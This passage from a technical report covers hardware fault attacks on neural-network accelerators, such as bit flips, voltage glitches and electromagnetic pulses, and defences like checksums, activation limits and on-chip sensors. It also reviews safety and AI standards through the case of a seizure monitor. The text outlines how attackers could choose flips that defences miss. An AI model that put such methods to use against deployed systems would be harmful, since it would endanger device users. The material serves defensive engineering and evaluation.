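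In a simulated attack, 500 chosen flips lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 to 10.1%, and the correction raised it to 94.9%. Another attack lowered Llama-3-8B's score on multiple-choice questions from 70% to 37%, and the correction restored it completely. Based on a computer-generated design, a circuit that detects any single flip as the weights load would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

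The tests cover only bit flips in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the check bits. Flips caused by cosmic rays or Rowhammer would not be limited to the protected layers, so the correction would probably work less well in practice.

### Limits on activation values

A chip can detect a value as extreme as the 49,152 in the earlier bit-flip example without checking the calculation. The designer runs ordinary inputs through the network and records the smallest and largest activations in each layer. During use, the chip replaces any value outside its layer's range with the nearest limit. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, Ranger.

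If the largest recorded activation is 50, the chip replaces 49,152 with 50. The new value is still wrong, but it no longer dominates the next sum. The method can't detect a wrong value inside the range, and it distorts correct values larger than any the designer recorded.

Altenbernd and colleagues calculate the limit from the weights and the input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no output can be larger than the length of its row of weights times the length of the input, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. To save memory, they use the length of the longest row for every output. In the example, the limit is √34 × √52, or about 42.05. The faulty output of 58 exceeds this limit, but if a fault changed the first output from 14 to 30, only the checksum would detect it.

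In a large layer, the limit is much looser. If the weights and inputs behave like random numbers, a typical output in a layer with 4,096 inputs is only 1/64 of the limit, so a fault can make that output 60 times too large without triggering an alarm.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared this limit with Gao and colleagues' checksum. The limit detected 99% as many faults as the checksum, and neither method gave a false alarm in the fault-free runs. The limit's overhead was below 5%, and close to zero for the larger models. Neither these figures nor the 6% to 13% overhead for checksums includes the time needed to calculate the limits and tolerances.

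The 99% compares the two methods and isn't the share of faults they caught. Both missed many flips in the lower bits, some of which changed the model's answer. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the limit detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum, because the router chooses which subnetworks process each word and small errors can change that choice. Since the router is a tiny part of the model, a designer could use checksums there and limits everywhere else.

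In *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), counters on the chip record statistics for each layer beyond the largest value, such as the average activation and the share of values near zero, and a classifier compares them with a profile from fault-free runs. When the classifier detects an attack, the chip finds the layers that have changed most and resets their extreme weights to each layer's average. This restored nearly the full accuracy of vision models but only part of the accuracy of language models.

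The classifier's detection accuracy was up to 98% for vision models and between 74% and 95% for language models. The circuits would add less than 4% to the accelerator's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to its response time. However, the accuracy figures come from a large classifier in software, while the overhead estimates are for a much smaller one designed for the chip, so it isn't clear that one device could achieve both the accuracy and the low overhead.

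### Computing the answer twice

The most general defence is to run the same calculation twice and compare the results. This catches errors of any size in any operation, but only if the two runs differ. A flipped weight affects both runs in the same way, and a permanent defect can too if both runs use the same circuit. Using a second chip with its own copy of the weights avoids both problems. With three copies, a majority vote can also correct an error, as in the traffic-light controller that kept three copies of its table.

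Gao and colleagues put the overhead of full duplication at more than 200%. A second run should add only about 100%, plus the time for the comparison, so their figure may include the first run.

Language models can be checked with less computation by repeating only the step in which a fault does the most harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that this is often the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, because the rest of the answer builds on it. The model first processes the whole prompt and produces a token. It then reuses its stored numbers for the prompt to produce that token again, and starts over if the two tokens differ.

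This method caught 82.2% of the harmful faults injected before or during the first token and delayed that token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the stored numbers for the prompt, so both attempts gave the same wrong token. The method doesn't cover faults later in the answer. It works best when the model always chooses the most likely token, because with random choices the two tokens can differ without any fault.

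Designers can also copy only the most important bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) proposes storing several copies of the sign bits of the most influential weights and taking a majority vote. Without protection, an attack with up to ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 89% on average. Protecting 100 weights limited the reduction to 59%, and protecting about 1% of all weights eliminated it.

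### Sensors on the chip

A sensor can detect the disturbance itself, before it causes a wrong number. One common design uses a dummy path that is slightly slower than the slowest real path through the logic. In the earlier timing example, the real path needs 0.90 nanoseconds of a 1-nanosecond clock period, including 0.75 nanoseconds for logic. Suppose the dummy path has 0.80 nanoseconds of logic and needs 0.95 in total. If a voltage dip slows all logic by 10%, the real path takes 0.975 nanoseconds and still finishes in time, but the dummy path takes 1.03 nanoseconds, misses the clock edge and triggers an alarm.

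The sensor will therefore also react to harmless dips. It can miss a laser or a small electromagnetic coil aimed at a distant part of the chip, and it doesn't detect bits that Rowhammer flips in a separate memory chip.

*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* presents what Maji, Lee and colleagues describe as the first accelerator chip with built-in detection of fault attacks. The chip uses lightweight cryptography to check whether the model has changed. The later article *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* explains that the same circuits also detect clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses. A pulse that disturbs the network's calculation is likely to disturb a nearby cryptographic calculation too, where a single wrong bit usually changes the whole result.

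Combining the two functions saves circuitry and covers corruption in both weights and calculations. This approach has also been demonstrated on a real chip, whereas the SANAI and BARE-AI circuits exist only as designs.

### How many alarms are real?

If one batch of inputs in a million is faulty, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each faulty batch it catches. In a billion batches, 1,000 would be faulty and the detector would catch 990 of them, but it would also flag 0.1% of the healthy batches, which is about a million.

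The ratio depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Faulty batches | True alarms per billion batches | False alarms per billion batches | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 990 | 999,999 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990,000 | 999,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900,000 | 990,000 | 0.1 |

The same detector is almost useless as evidence of a rare natural fault but quite reliable during a sustained attack.

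If one batch in a million is faulty, a detector needs a specificity of about 99.9999% for half its alarms to be real. Demonstrating that specificity takes about three million fault-free batches without an alarm. Gao and colleagues' 100,000 trials show only that false alarms occur in fewer than one in 33,000 multiplications. A language model with 32 layers and seven large multiplications per layer could still have a false alarm every 150 tokens.

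Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-free runs are stronger evidence that the same checksum rarely raises false alarms. They ran 2,000 prompts on each of four models. Even if the answers averaged only ten tokens, that is about 16 million multiplications without a false alarm, which puts the false-alarm rate below one in five million.

Whether false alarms matter also depends on the response. Repeating 0.1% of all batches adds only 0.1% to computing time, but taking a machine out of service after every alarm would soon leave a data center with no machines running. Google accepted many false alarms when it trained Gemini 2.5, and only 6% of the steps it repeated revealed real corruption. If a seizure detector processes 120 stretches of recording an hour and its fault check has 99.9% specificity, it would give a false fault alarm about every eight hours, so it should repeat the calculation before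 alerting the patient.

When a system repeats a calculation after a checksum mismatch, it should compare the two outputs as well as rerun the checksum, because a mismatch caused by rounding will recur every time the identical calculation is run.

### Attackers who know the defence

A detector that catches 99% of random faults may catch none of an attacker's, because the attacker can look for the remaining 1%. The tests differ a lot in how much the attacker knew:

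| Defence | Most demanding reported test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums (Khosla; Gao and colleagues) | Random bit flips | Most large errors caught, small ones missed |
| Calculated limit (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Random bit flips | Close to checksums, except in the router |
| First token computed twice | Random faults | 82.2% of harmful faults caught |
| Activation statistics (BARE-AI) | Attacker who knows the monitored statistics | At least 93.8% detection accuracy |
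| Hidden check bits (SANAI) | Attacker who knows the code but not the key | 23 times as many errors needed for the same damage |

The BARE-AI result is encouraging because the attacker chose both the flips and the inputs to keep the monitored statistics normal. But it comes from one search, and a better search might do more damage without detection. SANAI's protection depends on the key, so an attacker who can read the key from the device could plan flips that overload the correction.

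In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) add random dummy operations to the computation so that carefully chosen bit flips act more like random ones. They report that the model kept its accuracy in tests where attackers responded by flipping more bits.

Defences can fail when the attack changes. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that its sign-flip attack fully or largely bypassed the existing defences it was tried on. The paper tested its own defence, the copied sign bits, against an established attack with at most ten flips. An attacker who knows which 1% of the weights have copies could look for weights to flip among the other 99%.

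## Standards and legal requirements for testing

Manufacturers decide how to protect and test a chip unless a standard or law sets a minimum. The main standards for electrical medical devices come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following them is formally voluntary, but most applications to sell such devices in the United States rely on them, according to *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

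### Electromagnetic immunity

Each part of the IEC 61000-4 series describes how to apply one kind of disturbance. IEC 60601-1-2 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2020) specifies which of these tests a medical device must pass and how strong each disturbance must be. It bases the levels on the strongest disturbances that a manufacturer could reasonably expect where people use the device, such as a home or a hospital.

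Element Science, which makes a wearable defibrillator called the Jewel, publishes the levels it tested. They appear in this table, together with the mains tests from another manufacturer's *Guidance and Manufacturer's Declaration*:

| Test | What the laboratory does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Static discharge | Applies sparks to the device | 8,000 volts by contact, 15,000 through air |
| Radio field | Exposes the device to radio waves from 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz | 20 volts per metre |
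| Nearby transmitters | Imitates phones and two-way radios | 9 to 28 volts per metre |
| Radio signals on cables | Adds a radio-frequency voltage to the cables | 3 volts, or 6 in some bands |
| Mains magnetic field | Places the device in a 50 or 60 Hz field | 30 amps per metre |
| Close magnetic field | Imitates equipment such as electronic tag readers | 7.5 to 65 amps per metre |
| Mains disturbances | Applies bursts, surges and interruptions | Up to 2,000 volts, or no power for 5 seconds |

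Home devices are usually tested in a radio field of 10 volts per metre. The Jewel's higher level probably comes from a separate standard for defibrillators. Empatica (2020) declares 10 volts per metre for its E4 wristband, which records signals such as skin conductance. The company didn't test radio signals on cables because the wristband's USB cable is shorter than 1 metre.

For nearby transmitters, IEC 60601-1-2 calculates the field E in volts per metre from the transmitter's power P in watts and its distance d in metres:

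E = 6 × √P / d

A 2-watt radio at 30 centimetres gives 28 volts per metre, the highest level in the table. By the same formula, the field within about a metre of a 3-watt transmitter exceeds the home level of 10 volts per metre. The formula is unreliable very close to an antenna, but measurements also show strong fields there. *Adhoc electromagnetic compatibility testing of non-implantable medical devices and radio frequency identification* (2013) reports up to 89 volts per metre at 2.5 centimetres from a tag reader. The required levels at the time were 3 and 10 volts per metre, and the readers interfered with some of the medical devices.

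An attacker who hides a transmitter next to a device can easily exceed the test levels. The IEC acknowledges that the standard doesn't cover every disturbance and leaves manufacturers to assess the rest.

### Would a device that classifies worse fail?

Under IEC 60601-1-2, a medical device has to keep its "essential performance", meaning any clinical function whose loss or decline beyond certain limits would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer chooses the pass criteria by deciding which functions qualify and setting the limits.

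Pass criteria can be very lenient. One requirement for a sleep mask in Noctura's *Guidance and Manufacturer's Declaration* is that it returns to normal by itself after the test. That may be fine for a sleep mask, but a seizure detector judged this way could miss every seizure during the test and still pass.

The FDA recommends stricter criteria that are quantitative, specific to the device and written down before the test. A device may take time to recover from a brief disturbance such as a spark, but it should perform as specified throughout a continuous one such as a radio field. By this standard, a detector whose sensitivity dropped below its stated limit in a radio field would fail. But the guidance isn't binding, and the manufacturer still chooses the limit.

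A manufacturer might also argue that detection isn't essential performance. The IEC 60601 standards cover safety but generally not effectiveness, so the FDA also recommends IEC 60601-4-2 for testing whether a device still works as intended. The IEC (2024) has since published a new edition of that document.

The official rating of a seizure monitor's risk can be milder than the danger of a missed seizure suggests. In 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of EpiMonitor, Empatica's wrist-worn seizure monitor, for use alongside other monitoring (FDA, 2025). The published summary rates the software as a "moderate" concern because a failure could cause minor injury.

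Even a strict criterion can't reveal a detector's failure if the test doesn't exercise the detector. *Radiated radiofrequency immunity testing of automated external defibrillators* (2011) describes a defibrillator standard of the time under which laboratories applied the radio field without a simulated heartbeat on the electrodes, so the test couldn't show whether the device would still recognize a dangerous heart rhythm. IEC 60601-1-2 now requires signals that simulate a patient.

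In the radio test, laboratories raise the frequency by at most 1% at a time, which means about 350 steps from 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz. Playing one 30-second seizure at each step takes 3 hours, or about 24 hours if the laboratory tests four sides of the device with two antenna orientations. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 percentage points requires about 35 seizures per step, which would take more than a month of continuous testing.

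A quicker method is to record the detector's score instead of waiting for missed alarms. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, an offset of 2 points in either direction would leave sensitivity at 86% or more and specificity at about 93% or more. The manufacturer could set 2 points as the largest acceptable offset and play full seizure recordings only at the frequencies that change the score most. This method would miss disturbances that affect only seizure recordings.

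A test's result can also depend on how fast the field's strength varies. In the basic radio test, it varies 1,000 times a second. If an amplifier rectifies this signal, it produces a false 1,000 Hz wave, which the filter in a brain-wave recorder should remove. Element Science instead varied the field 5 times a second, a rate that can be mistaken for a body signal. A seizure detector tested only with 1,000 Hz modulation could pass and still be vulnerable to slower interference. The FDA mentions that a manufacturer's risk analysis can add other modulation frequencies.

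In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Non-electroencephalogram (EEG) physiological signal based seizure monitoring system* covers seizure monitors that don't record brain waves. It requires manufacturers to test electromagnetic compatibility and to run clinical tests that report the share of seizures detected and the false alarm rate. It doesn't require them to measure detection during electromagnetic interference.

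Clinical data can include some natural disturbances. In its less sensitive mode, EpiMonitor's algorithm found all 17 adult seizures in hospital recordings, but only 2,896 of 3,625 (80%) in home recordings, which were made with an older wristband. The 80% figure reflects any interference in those homes, but nobody can tell how many of the missed seizures it caused.

### Fault coverage in road vehicles

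The car industry has numerical targets for hardware faults. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262 (2018), comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It assigns each safety function a level from A to D, based on how severe an accident could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The three higher levels have these targets, which are recommendations at level B:

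| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Under 100 |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Under 100 |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Under 10 |

The single-point fault metric is

1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

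The latent-fault metric covers faults that stay unnoticed and become dangerous only when a second one occurs, such as a broken checksum circuit.

Suppose an accelerator has 1,000 faults per billion hours and its checksums catch 95% of them. If the other 50 are all dangerous, the metric is 95%, which is enough only for level B. Engineers can inject faults to find out how many of the 50 are dangerous. If half never lead to a dangerous decision, 25 dangerous faults remain and the metric rises to 97.5%, which is enough for level C.

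ISO 26262 strongly recommends fault injection at levels C and D to check that safety mechanisms work, but the result depends on the fault model. If more realistic faults showed that 40 of the 50 were dangerous, the metric would be 96% and the accelerator would fail to meet level C. This is a practical problem because software injection and particle-beam results differ widely, as described earlier.

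These targets cover random hardware faults. They don't cover deliberate faults or a network that misjudges a scene on a healthy chip. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) brings AI errors into the same safety process, including insufficient outputs from the network, systematic errors in development, and random hardware errors. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

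### Robustness of neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is specifically about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove a property for every input in a defined range. One such property is that the answer stays the same for every input x′ that differs from x by no more than ε:

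class(x′) = class(x) whenever |x′ − x| ≤ ε

This statement allows for errors in the inputs but not in the weights or the calculation. A proof of it can therefore cover sensor interference within ε, but not a flipped bit in a weight or drift in a memory cell. A similar proof could allow a range for each weight. But the methods in the series are mainly for changed inputs, so a network that passes such an assessment may still give wrong outputs on a faulty chip.

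### Rating physical attacks

Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Independent laboratories try to break the product and rate each successful attack by the effort it took. The general evaluation manual gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
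| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Closely guarded secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

An attack scores 18 if it takes a skilled person (3 points) a month (4) and requires some restricted information (3), moderately difficult access (4) and specialized equipment (4). The easiest attack determines the product's rating. If a feasible attack scores below 10, the product gets no rating for resistance. A product gets the highest rating only if every feasible attack scores at least 25.

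Ratings can go out of date. If someone publishes the method and a program that runs it, a layperson might need only a day and no restricted information to carry out the attack, which would then score 8. For smart cards, laboratories score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, which shows the difference.

The method suits voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers well, because these attacks mostly require time, skill and equipment. But the evaluation covers only the security goals that the manufacturer states. If the only stated goal is to protect a secret key, a product can get a high rating even if a glitch makes its neural network misclassify every input.

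### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used.

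The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds mechanisms that let a system stop safely. Systems that keep learning need protection against biased outputs being fed back into later learning.

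On cybersecurity, the article requires a system to resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Its list of AI-specific attacks includes poisoned training data and adversarial examples but not hardware faults. The general requirement is broad enough to cover Rowhammer or a voltage glitch, but a manufacturer who worked only from the list could overlook them.

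The article contains no fault rates, required tests or pass limits. Technical standards are meant to supply these, and a manufacturer who follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. But only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline with chapters on resistance to errors and on backup plans.

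The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products. A device already on the market by the 2028 date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission can also limit individual requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

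### A wearable seizure monitor with an analog chip

Imagine a company that sells the seizure detector for home use in Europe and the United States. The network runs on a crossbar of phase-change memory. The company follows IEC 60601-1-2, tests the detector on patients and, from August 2028, has to comply with Article 15. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because the device isn't part of a road vehicle, and a Common Criteria evaluation would normally be voluntary. These disturbances could still go untested:

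| Disturbance | Closest requirement | What can go untested |
|---|---|---|
| Slow false waves from a nearby transmitter | Radio field test | Strong fields, slow modulation and frequencies between the steps |
| Differences between analog chips | Immunity and clinical tests | Detection on chips other than those in the tests |
| Flipped bits and stuck cells | Safety with a single fault | The effect on sensitivity, since no coverage target applies |
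| Voltage glitches, lasers and local heating | Article 15 on cybersecurity | All of them, since no test method is set |
| Drift over months | Article 15 on consistent performance | Sensitivity late in the device's life |

The frequency steps matter because aliasing depends on the exact frequency. At 100 MHz, a 1% step is 1 MHz, but with a converter that takes 1,000 samples a second, the alias runs through its whole range every 1,000 Hz. A test can therefore easily skip a tone that would produce a convincing false brain wave and that an attacker could find by tuning a transmitter. The 100.01 kHz tone from the earlier aliasing example is below the range of both main radio tests, which start at 150 kHz for cables and 80 MHz for fields.

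Safety tests under IEC 60601 use a representative sample, often a single device. Each analog chip has its own pattern of errors, so one chip passing is weaker evidence that others would pass than it would be for digital chips. The company would have to measure the detection performance of several chips, or check every chip before sale.

IEC 60601 requires a device to remain safe when any single fault occurs, so the company would probably have to consider a stuck cell in its hazard analysis. But no rule for the detector sets a coverage figure like the 90% to 99% for cars. The company could reasonably conclude that a single stuck cell is harmless without checking which cells matter most.

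A company could satisfy the wording of Article 15 and still leave patients unprotected against drift. If drift shrank the chip's scores to 70% of their original values and nothing corrected them, the example detector's sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 19%, while its accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 98.4%. A company that declared only accuracy in its instructions could then report that the detector had improved. Article 15 requires the "relevant" accuracy measures, so a regulator could insist on sensitivity, but no published European standard for AI yet specifies it.
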